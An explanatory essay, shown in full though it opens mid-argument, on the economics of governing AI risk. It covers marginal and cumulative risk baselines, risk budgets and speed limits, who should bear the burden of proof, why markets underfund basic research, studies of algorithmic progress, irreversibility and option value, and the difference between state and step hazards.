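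It also starts when companies take one another's behaviour as given. If two labs have equally dangerous models, each may reason that the other will release, so its own release adds no risk. Both then release, and together they create the whole risk, though each counts its own contribution as zero. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Precautions at any one mine would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Jones describes the race between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

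A baseline that includes the latest models hides growth in cumulative risk, because once a dangerous model is available, companies judge the next one against it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model could then appear safe while the cumulative risk became unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still have no shared baseline.

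### Budgets, fixed baselines and speed limits

One reply is to set a budget for the total. With a budget of 2%, four releases that each add 0.5% would use up almost all of it, and a fifth would exceed it. Splitting a release into smaller pieces would not reduce the total, though better safeguards on existing models could free some of the budget. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes limits of this kind for the components of a single AI system, with continual monitoring to update the estimates as the system and its surroundings change. A budget for the whole industry would be harder to run, because someone would have to divide it among competing companies and could not directly observe how much each had used.

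Another option is to measure every model against the same fixed point, such as the technology of 2023. Anthropic does this for one threshold, which covers help with new biological or chemical weapons. The threshold is met if the model replaces rare experts whom a team would have needed with only the best AI of 2023. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says fixed baselines are consistent but warns that they could hold developers back when others do not stop. Fixed baselines also become a worse guide to individual decisions over time. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, the 2023 comparison correctly shows that the world has become riskier, but it exaggerates how much one company could reduce the risk by refusing to release its own model.

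A regulator needs the fixed baseline to judge whether the industry's total risk is acceptable. A company needs the current baseline to estimate what its own release would change, but companies go wrong when they use that baseline to argue that the total risk is acceptable.

A cap on the rate of added risk would give researchers time to improve safeguards between steps. If the cap allowed all developers together to add at most one percentage point a year, they could not get around it by releasing models in smaller steps. Total risk would need a limit too, because a 1% chance of catastrophe every year for 20 years gives a cumulative chance of about 18%.

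### Forecasting benefits before a model exists

These methods all focus on the risk term, but benefits are hard to forecast too. Developers can use scaling laws to predict a model's loss before training, but not what customers will do with the model. When they decide whether to train it, they therefore have only a rough idea of its value and an even rougher idea of its dangers.

The test can also have different results before and after training. Suppose training costs $1 billion, and the model is equally likely to bring benefits of $500 million or $2.5 billion. The expected benefit is $1.5 billion, so training is worthwhile if the expected harm is below $500 million. If the benefits turn out to be only $500 million, they do not cover the cost of training. But that money is already spent, so releasing the model is still worthwhile if the expected harm is below $500 million. A regulator who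 looks only at finished models would therefore approve some that should not have been trained.

Anthropic's policy commits it to explain in regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The policy does not require it to quantify either. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. A company that profits from a release has a reason to be optimistic about the benefits, even if it is honest about the risks.

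### Who should have to prove the case

Neither term can be measured precisely, so the test needs a default for when the evidence is inconclusive. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues in comments to the White House that the burden of proof should fall on regulators, who should act only to correct a demonstrated market failure and only when the benefits exceed the costs. AI has so many uses that rules written in advance will probably block some good ones and miss some bad ones. Rules also tend to outlast the reasons for them, because nothing removes a bad rule the way losing customers removes a bad product. Existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already cover many harms, and waiting preserves the option of writing better rules later.

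ICLE's preferred precedent is a 2004 US law that barred most safety rules to protect passengers on commercial spacecraft until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent. In ICLE's view, the delay helped a new industry grow and gave regulators data to work with.

The precedent is weaker for catastrophic risks. Passengers chose to fly, and the government kept its power to protect the public on the ground, whereas people who might die in an AI-assisted attack have not chosen that risk. Learning from accidents also works only if the accidents are small enough.

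The main reasons for placing the burden on developers instead are that a developer knows the most about its model, collects the revenue, and can usually postpone a release, whereas a catastrophe or the publication of a model's weights is irreversible. Anthropic recommends requiring every frontier developer whose models reach certain dangerous capabilities to make "a strong argument" that they will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it is less willing to bind itself alone. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to making an "affirmative case" for safety at one threshold for automated AI research, and dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic still promises to meet the higher standard, and to delay if necessary, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

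Either rule could decide the outcome in advance if the standard of proof were too high. Nobody can prove whether a model adds more or less than a 1 in 34,000 chance of disaster, so demanding proof of safety from developers would amount to a ban, and demanding proof of danger from regulators would amount to a licence for everything. A workable rule has to accept weaker evidence and assign the burden of proof according to the possible harm. A slightly better translation model could be released unless someone showed a problem with it, while the developer of a model that might help to build a biological weapon would have to justify the release first. Applying this rule still requires knowing which kind of model is being assessed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

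## How incremental improvement differs from fundamental research

A social cost-benefit test requires at least a rough forecast of what a project will produce. A lab can usually make that forecast for the next version of its product, but not for an attempt to discover a new way for machines to learn. Governments have long separated these two kinds of work when they decide which research to fund and which results to restrict. Legal exemptions for AI research also raise the question of where the boundary between the two lies.

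### Official definitions

Statisticians in many countries follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.) It divides research and development, or R&D, into three types:

- **Basic research** seeks new knowledge of the foundations of things, with no particular use in view.
- **Applied research** seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim.
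- **Experimental development** draws on existing knowledge to make new or better products, and produces some additional knowledge along the way.

The OECD counts work as R&D only if it is new, creative, uncertain in its outcome, planned, and reproducible by others. It distinguishes types of R&D mainly by how the researchers expect to use the results, but also by how soon the results could find a use and how many fields they might serve. The label therefore depends on what people expect beforehand, whatever they find.

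A new training run would usually count as experimental development. In one of the OECD's examples, studying a class of chemical reactions is basic research, optimising one of them to make a useful plastic is applied research, and "scaling up" the laboratory process is experimental development. Training a larger version of a model that worked well when small resembles the last step. A routine upgrade may not be R&D, because a software upgrade qualifies only if it contains a technical advance that adds to the stock of knowledge.

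The OECD also splits the cost of large projects between R&D and other spending. The first of a new line of nuclear power stations may use mostly existing technology and sell electricity from the start, so only the extra cost of its experimental features counts as R&D. By the same rule, if a $1 billion training run would have cost $900 million with proven methods, only $100 million would count as R&D.

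The United States has a different definition for deciding which results to restrict. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), also known as NSDD-189, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development. The policy covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, so a company's own training run falls outside it, but the definition can still be applied to one:

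| Work | OECD definition | US definition |
|---|---|---|
| Published study of how models learn to add | Basic research | Fundamental |
| The same study, kept secret | Basic research | Not fundamental |
| Published method for handling longer documents | Applied research | Fundamental |
| Training run for a new flagship model | Experimental development | Not fundamental |
| Tuned release made entirely with known methods | Probably not R&D | Not fundamental |

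The economic case for treating fundamental research differently depends on both the OECD's criterion, that nobody yet knows what the results will be good for, and the American one, that other people can build on them.

### Why markets may supply too little research

Two economists who worked with the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, made the classic argument. Richard Nelson published his version in 1959, and Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave a more general one. It has three premises:

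1. **The results are uncertain.** Firms avoid some risky projects that would be worthwhile on average. They cannot simply insure themselves, because a researcher with insurance against failure would have less reason to succeed. A large company can spread its risk over many small projects, but only imperfectly.
2. **The results are hard to own.** Using an idea in a product reveals part of it, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Selling an idea is difficult too. Buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.
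3. **Many people can use the results at once.** Copying information costs almost nothing, so society gains most if everyone can use it for free. But a price of zero would leave the inventor with nothing to pay for the research.

Arrow concludes that free markets will invest too little in research, especially basic research. The results of basic research are used mainly in other research, where their value is harder to predict and to charge for. Suppose a firm discovers that some metal resists heat. It might collect a fee from everyone who uses the metal, but it could hardly charge an inventor who hears of the discovery and tests similar metals.

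Nelson saw that a company with many products has more reason to do basic research, because it is more likely to find a use for whatever it discovers. DuPont, for example, let Wallace Carothers explore a new field of chemistry with no product in mind, and his work led to nylon.

### Why improvements are different

Arrow also compared what an inventor can earn from small and large improvements. In his model, many firms compete to make a product, and an inventor who finds a cheaper way to make it charges them a royalty. In an example with invented numbers, the product costs $60 to make, and customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price, so they buy 40 at a price of $60.

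| New cost per unit | Most profitable royalty | Inventor earns | Customers gain | Total gain if the method were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $10 | $400 | $0 | $450 |
| $10 | $45 | $2,025 | $212.50 | $3,250 |

With the smaller improvement, the inventor takes the whole $10 saving and the price stays at $60. With the larger one, the inventor earns the most by letting the price fall to $55, so customers share the gain. The inventor captures 89% of what society could have gained from the smaller improvement, but only 62% from the larger one. Arrow tentatively infers that markets are biased against major inventions.

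If this argument is right, markets probably neglect incremental work less than fundamental work, but they don't necessarily overinvest in it. Overinvestment can come from what economists call business stealing. Suppose a lab spends $600 million on a slightly better model. The model takes $1 billion of sales from rivals and gives users $100 million of extra value. Ignoring running costs, the lab gains $400 million. But the rivals' lost sales cancel out the lab's new ones, so society has spent $600 million to gain $100 million.

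Business stealing makes the private return to research higher than the social return, while knowledge spillovers make it lower. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the two effects in a 2013 study of US manufacturers. They found that research by small firms had lower social returns because those firms worked in technological niches.

### Evidence from French companies

In *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) estimated how far firms underinvest in basic research. They used 13,708 yearly records of French firms from 2000 to 2006, which separated spending on basic and applied research. As Nelson had predicted, firms in more industries spent relatively more on basic research. Each additional industry raised the ratio of basic to applied spending by about three percentage points, or half the average ratio for a firm in a single industry.

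Firms in more industries may do more basic research because firms that were good at it expanded into more industries. To check, Akcigit and colleagues studied differences in breadth that came from a historical accident. In the 1980s, the French state had merged often unrelated companies into large conglomerates. Firms that the state had partly owned in that period were still in more industries two decades later, and the estimated effect of this extra breadth on basic research was larger than the simple correlation.

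They then built these results into a model of the whole economy, which gave the following estimates:

- Firms do not capture 68% of the benefits that their basic research has for other industries.
- The resulting mix of research lowers welfare by as much as losing 4.6 percentage points of consumption.
- Firms do too little basic research and too much applied research, while the total amount is close to the best level.
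- The best policy would pay 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research.

Subsidising all private research at the same rate does little good in this model, because it encourages the applied research that firms already overdo. A higher rate for basic research would tempt firms to label applied projects as basic, but it would still help as long as they misclassify less than half.

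The percentages do not apply directly to AI because the main model assumes that applied research helps only the industry it targets. A better general-purpose language model can help programmers, lawyers and translators at the same time.

### Judging a portfolio

When a lab tunes a model, it can test the result on users within weeks. The payoff from fundamental research may take decades and come from uses that nobody could have listed in a cost-benefit analysis at the start. Akcigit and colleagues describe how the laser, which they date to 1964, was later used in printers (1969), bar code scanners (1974), eye surgery (1987) and DVD players (1995).

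Even if people could list the possible outcomes, they would struggle to estimate their probabilities. If every project costs $10 million and a success is worth $2 billion, a project is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.5%.

| Chance of success | Average net value per project | Chance that 100 projects all fail | Expected successes in 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | −$2 million | 67% | 4 |
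| 2% | $30 million | 13% | 20 |

Nobody can tell from a proposal whether its chance of success is 0.4% or 2%. Seeing the result does not help much, since the project will almost certainly fail in either case. But a funder with 1,000 finished projects can tell 4 successes from 20. For this reason, Arrow suggests setting research budgets by the average return on past research. He also recommends starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as evidence comes in.

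According to Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, the benefits of a specific programme are very hard to estimate, but the average return is fairly straightforward to estimate. He estimates that each dollar of R&D produces about $5.50 of extra GDP on average, or $11 when other benefits are included.

A funder deciding whether to increase its budget needs to know the marginal return. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, as they do in the idea-production equation when β is positive, the next dollar will return less than the average dollar. According to an essay published by OpenMind, governments can't determine from a history of pleasant surprises how much to spend or how to divide the money between fields.

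Nelson later decided that the early theory had not taken uncertainty seriously enough. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he explains that people often failed to imagine the path research eventually took, let alone give it a probability. Averaging over a portfolio avoids the need to foresee each path, but still assumes that future research will resemble past research.

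### The transformer and a few large gains

The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, shows that an invention's purpose can be a poor guide to its importance. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, so it would probably count as applied research under the OECD's definition. They also published it, and competitors such as OpenAI built products on it.

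Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much the transformer and other inventions improved training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They undid individual improvements in small modern models and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the usual design before the transformer, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

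The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gives the following breakdown:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
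| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The second, from Hoffmann's 2022 scaling law, only corrected a training recipe, but it produced a larger gain than most inventions.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that measured progress depends heavily on the baseline. If a lab trained increasingly large transformers of one fixed design, their efficiency would seem to improve by 63% each year relative to LSTMs, but would stay at twice that of ordinary transformers. Some progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from an old idea that yields larger gains as models grow.

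The breakdown is uncertain because the models had at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than models in practical use, and because small errors in the LSTM's scaling exponent would change the results considerably. The total is 6.5 times smaller than an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Better data and inventions the study did not include could explain the difference.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the leading public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the improvement in data came from collecting more web pages and filtering them better, which is incremental work.

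The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they measure only the progress made after that invention, the largest one. They also warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of newer methods was to make very large training runs possible. Epoch AI says in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that data quality and a few scale-dependent changes could explain most of the gains from software.

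### Scaling and the "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, contrasted the two kinds of work in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies loved scaling because it was a "very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas investing in open-ended research is much harder. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and concluded that AI was back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

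Sutskever clarified a few days later that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He also has a stake in the argument, because his company's prospects depend on ideas mattering more than compute. It had raised $3 billion, less than its main competitors spend on experiments in a year.

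Sutskever argued that new ideas need only modest compute, since no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. Patel replied that the transformer became important only as people tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Gundlach and colleagues' results support Patel's point. Some of the most valuable inventions may look ordinary, or even harmful, in small experiments, so a lab that never scales them up could miss them.

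Scaling is hard to classify. Training the next, larger model is incremental, because the lab knows the method and can forecast the loss. But the discovery that loss falls along a predictable curve was new knowledge that the industry built on.

Events since the interview have not settled the matter. OpenAI's president credited the company's sudden progress in pretraining in 2026 to two years of research, though that progress might also seem to support the case for scaling.

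### Reasoning models and unexpected dangers

Reasoning models show how quickly fundamental research can turn into incremental improvement. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and their gains came from further training. Further training is incremental by the usual definition, but when OpenAI built o1, nobody outside the company knew how well reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, although it also made the models more expensive to run. After o1 showed that the method worked, adding more reinforcement learning became a fairly safe investment, and competitors could copy the approach.

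Suppose a lab uses a proven method to train a chatbot on chemistry exercises, and later tests show it could help someone make a weapon. The training was incremental by any definition, and may not even have been R&D. If the lab then investigates where the ability came from, the investigation could be research, since the OECD counts new R&D on problems that appear after a product is finished. The definitions classify work by the knowledge people hope to gain, so they are a poor guide to how dangerous the result will be.

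### Three objections

One objection to favouring fundamental research in AI is that incremental work also has spillovers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a series of small improvements in how transformers handle long documents. A change in 2019 greatly reduced the memory they needed but made their output worse, and later changes recovered most of the lost quality. Labs also learn from each other's products, and several open-weight models have matched the abilities of closed ones within two to six months. If rivals can copy an improvement that quickly, its developer captures only part of the value and may invest too little in such work. However, developers may also invest too much because they can gain by taking customers from rivals, and nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI.

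Another objection is that the leading labs keep much of their fundamental research secret. When Patel asked how machines might learn as efficiently as people, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Anthropic likewise had METR withhold findings that could help other developers move faster. These two examples do not show how much research the labs keep secret, but secrecy matters for the economic argument because it gives a company more reason to pay for basic research while reducing the benefit to society of each result. A government that subsidised such work without requiring publication could be paying for a company's private advantage.

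Patents can have a similar effect. Nelson assumed in 1959 that nobody could patent basic scientific findings, and admitted in 2006 that he had been wrong. He still thought such patents were a bad idea, because progress in a field needs many people trying competing approaches. He also gave up the assumption that basic researchers have little interest in practical uses, and put computer science among the fields where people seek deep understanding to solve practical problems.

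The most serious objection is that a fundamental advance may carry more risk than an incremental one. A more efficient way to learn could make many models more capable at once, and nobody can take back the knowledge once others have it. The portfolio method offers little protection against this. In the earlier example, a portfolio with a 2% success rate earned $30 million per project. Suppose that a very rare project discovers a method that adds a 0.5% chance of killing all Americans, an expected harm of $17 trillion at the usual value of a life. The portfolio would then stop being worthwhile if more than about one project in 570,000 made such a discovery. But a record of 1,000 harmless projects could rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000.

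The calculation overstates the harm if other researchers would soon have made the same discovery. It also leaves out fundamental research that reduces risk, for instance by explaining why models misbehave. Every developer could use those results, which makes them valuable to society and hard for any one company to profit from.

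## Why deployment and research may call for different rules

A government that wants safer AI could leave research mostly free and keep its strictest rules for deployment. The argument for doing so combines four premises:

1. Most harm from AI comes from its use.
2. Regulators can observe how people use a model, and its developer can withdraw it if something goes wrong.
3. Research benefits many people besides those who pay for it.
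4. Society loses little when a small improvement arrives late.

Each of the four premises holds only partly. If all of them held fully, strict rules for deployment would prevent a lot of harm with few drawbacks, while strict rules for research would prevent little harm and have major drawbacks.

### How far the premises hold

A model can contribute to fraud, disinformation or bad medical advice only when someone runs it, and the damage usually grows with the number of users. But a lab also has to run a model to study it, so some use comes before any release. If the danger is that someone builds a weapon with the model's help, a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

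A developer that offers a model only over the internet can keep records and withdraw access, but one that has published the weights can do neither. Even when a supplier can still switch a system off, people may have come to depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

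The spillovers from research reach other people only if a lab publishes its results or rivals copy them. A method that makes models more dangerous spreads in the same way.

The cost of delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. Suppose today's models are worth $100 billion a year to their users and the next one would be worth $108 billion. Delaying it by three months would cost $2 billion. If no earlier model existed, the same delay would cost $27 billion. A rule that delayed every release by three months would keep users permanently three months behind, so if the value of AI rose by $8 billion every year, the rule would cost about $2 billion every year. Delay would cost more when a small technical gain makes a model good enough for a valuable new job.

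The four premises also don't account for learning. Delay may give people time to discover a danger, or it may postpone the experience that would reveal it. Economists have modelled both possibilities.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why it can be better to postpone a project that looks worthwhile. They considered wild land whose value was still uncertain, and which people could develop now or later but could never restore. The same reasoning applies to a technology that society cannot give up after adopting it.

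Suppose society can adopt a new AI system now or in a year. The system would bring benefits of $10 billion in the first year and $100 billion over all later years. It has a 20% chance of a hidden fault that would cause $300 billion of damage after the first year. By the end of that year, everyone will know whether the fault exists.

| Choice | Result if safe ($ billion) | Result if faulty ($ billion) | Expected value ($ billion) |
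|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 110 | −190 | 50 |
| Wait a year, then adopt only if safe | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Adopt now, and withdraw after a year if faulty | 110 | 10 | 90 |
| Wait a year but learn nothing, then adopt | 100 | −200 | 40 |

Irreversibly adopting the system now has a positive expected value, so a simple cost-benefit test would approve it. But waiting is worth $30 billion more, because it gives up $10 billion of benefits in the first year and avoids a 20% chance of losing $200 billion later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* calls this gain the quasi-option value and measures it against the better of the two immediate choices, adopting now or rejecting the system permanently.

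Waiting loses its advantage if society can withdraw the system in time, or if nobody learns anything during the delay. In this example, waiting would also be a mistake if the first year's benefits exceeded $40 billion.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows further warming. With AI, a patient who dies before a better treatment arrives cannot benefit from it later. The OECD also found little evidence on how much quasi-option value matters in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests, it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit other countries.

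### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman extend this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

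In the version behind their numerical example, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket contains the present value of what a sector that could not switch back would lose, where δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output and ρ is the discount rate.

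Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assume it would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and both technologies are equally productive at the start. Putting these figures into the formula gives the following path as long as no disaster occurs:

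| Year | Chance that a disaster is coming | Sectors that should have switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | The same if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Surprisingly, the economy should take longer to fully adopt a more capable technology than a less capable one. Greater capability makes an irreversible disaster far more harmful, while a short delay loses only the advantage the technology would have brought during that time. At a 4% discount rate, damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the multiple is 500.

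This result holds only if the damage would exceed the technology's output. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The time scale also depends on the assumptions, especially the 20-year average wait for a disaster. The technology here is as broad as AI as a whole, so the table does not imply that a lab should delay its next upgrade for decades.

Companies that bear only part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too early, and they may start with the wrong sectors. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a regulator can still help by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Both policies apply to how the technology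 is used, whereas a limit on research would hold back harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover the harm only by using AI. In his two-period economic model, if AI is harmful and a share *x* of the economy adopts it in the first period, society finds out with probability *x*. Full adoption would therefore show for certain whether AI is harmful, while a small trial would probably miss the harm.

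If society can reverse its decision, it should adopt AI fully when the chance of harm is below

(1 + v) × b / (d + v × b)

where b is the benefit per period, d is the damage per period if AI is harmful, and v is today's value of one unit of benefit in the second period. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs imply a plus.) Without any learning, the limit would be b/d. If b is 10, d is 100 and v is 0.9, learning by use raises the limit from 10% to about 17%.

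If the chance of harm is 15%, adoption has an expected loss of 5 in the first period. But it has an 85% chance of showing that AI is safe, which allows a gain of 10 in the second period. That chance is worth 7.65 today, so full adoption is worthwhile overall.

With the same numbers, the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period depends heavily on how society learns. The table's figures for learning by waiting are based on a 50% chance that researchers detect the harm during the first period if it exists.

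| How society learns | Can it reverse adoption? | 8% chance of harm | 11% chance of harm | 15% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | Yes or no | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| By waiting | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| By waiting | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| By use | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| By use | No | 65% | 44% | 0% |

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay because they assume that waiting produces information even without adoption, and that early adopters may be unable to turn back. Gans finds a case for earlier adoption because he assumes that information comes only from use. When adoption is irreversible, learning by use makes optimists more cautious and mild pessimists more willing to adopt.

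Researchers can learn about some of AI's harms from laboratory tests and about others from real use. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when a product behaves much the same in the laboratory as elsewhere, and gives drugs and building codes as examples. Tests are less informative when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A chatbot might discourage students at first and later give them better ways to learn, and a short trial would not reveal both effects. Researchers can test before release whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but they may need years of real use to learn how it affects schooling.

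A limited release falls between these cases. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026; first circulated in 2023) describes a developer who can try a model on a small group before offering it to everyone. The chance of learning something useful is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of testers, κ is the number that would guarantee an answer, and α is below 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, 100 testers give a 10% chance and 2,500 give a 50% chance. The first testers add the most to this chance, so at least a small test is worthwhile whenever an immediate full release looks too risky. This conclusion requires that the developer can withdraw the model afterwards and that setting up a test costs nothing.

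A tax on harm would not produce the right amount of testing, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks. Suppose a release would earn a developer $20 million and cause $50 million of expected harm, but the developer believes the harm will be only $5 million. The developer would go ahead even if the law made it pay for all the harm it caused. A regulator could charge optimistic developers more in advance, but developers would then have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

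Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the model at once or must test it on a limited group. It then uses the results to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model. Anthropic voluntarily took a similar approach in April 2026 when, to learn about the risks, it gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos.

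### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides over time how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company learns both by using the technology at a larger scale and by waiting. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too willing to take risks because it bears less of the harm than society does or receives more of the gain. The regulator does not know what the company will discover or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's.

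The regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology at each date if it were in control and had only its own information. It forbids the company to exceed that level but imposes no tax or other penalty below it, and it adjusts the limit as it learns more.

For example, a regulator might allow an AI agent 1 million users in January, 5 million in April and 20 million in July. If outside researchers found a serious fault in March, the regulator could keep the limit at 1 million. A developer that had privately found the fault in February could stop at 200,000 users.

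No rule can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator's own plan, because the company may know no more than the regulator. A company that scales up to the limit carries out that plan. If it stays below the limit, it has found a slower pace worthwhile despite its excessive appetite for risk, so a more cautious society would too. On average, society therefore does at least as well as under the plan, whatever the company learns.

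If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is also the only time-consistent rule with this guarantee. The regulator never has a reason to replace a time-consistent rule, so companies cannot gain by waiting for a new one.

The theorem does not determine how strict the limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. They accept that AI may still be some way from needing such a policy. In hindsight, they consider the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

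"Scale" can mean either development or deployment in their analysis, so it supports limiting speed without showing which of the two to slow down.

### State hazard and step hazard

The choice of rules depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard grows with the time a model is in use, since every month gives it another chance to cause harm. Step hazard comes from each advance, when a lab trains a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes.

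Suppose a lab trains four models in two years, one every six months, and each carries a step hazard of 1%. The state hazard is 0.1% a month while the first model is the most capable in use, then 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4% a month for its successors.

| Policy | Period | Models trained | Total state hazard | Total step hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model at once | 2 years | 4 | 6% | 4% |
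| Release every model six months late | 2 years | 4 | 3.6% | 4% |
| Develop half as fast | 2 years | 2 | 3.6% | 2% |
| Develop half as fast for longer | 4 years | 4 | 12% | 4% |

(Adding hazards in this way slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe.)

Slower deployment reduces state hazard but does not change step hazard. Slower development reduces both over two years. If the lab eventually trains all four models, however, step hazard returns to 4%, and state hazard doubles because people use each model for twice as long. A complete pause in development stops new step hazard, but the models already in use continue to add state hazard.

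The example assumes that nobody gets better at preventing harm. If safety researchers use the extra time well, slower development can reduce both hazards for later models. In Gan's model of pacing, the main unknown is how productive that research is.

Rules for deployment suit people who worry mostly about fraud, bad advice or accidents among users. They do much less to address the concern that the greatest danger comes when a lab first trains and runs a stronger system.

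### Knowledge and weights that nobody can take back

The earlier paper *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) treats research itself as irreversible. People who have learned to build a bomb, for example, will always know how. In the paper's model, the regulator lets a company experiment freely up to a hard quota and adjusts the quota as the regulator learns.

In their analysis, a tax on each additional unit of research can fail badly. As long as nothing goes wrong, the company may become slightly more confident at every stage, just enough to make another step seem worth the tax, even when a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped. This is most likely when the harm is sudden and extreme, as with an engineered pandemic, because the company can take false comfort from the absence of harm until the disaster happens. A hard quota stops the company regardless of how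 confident it has become.

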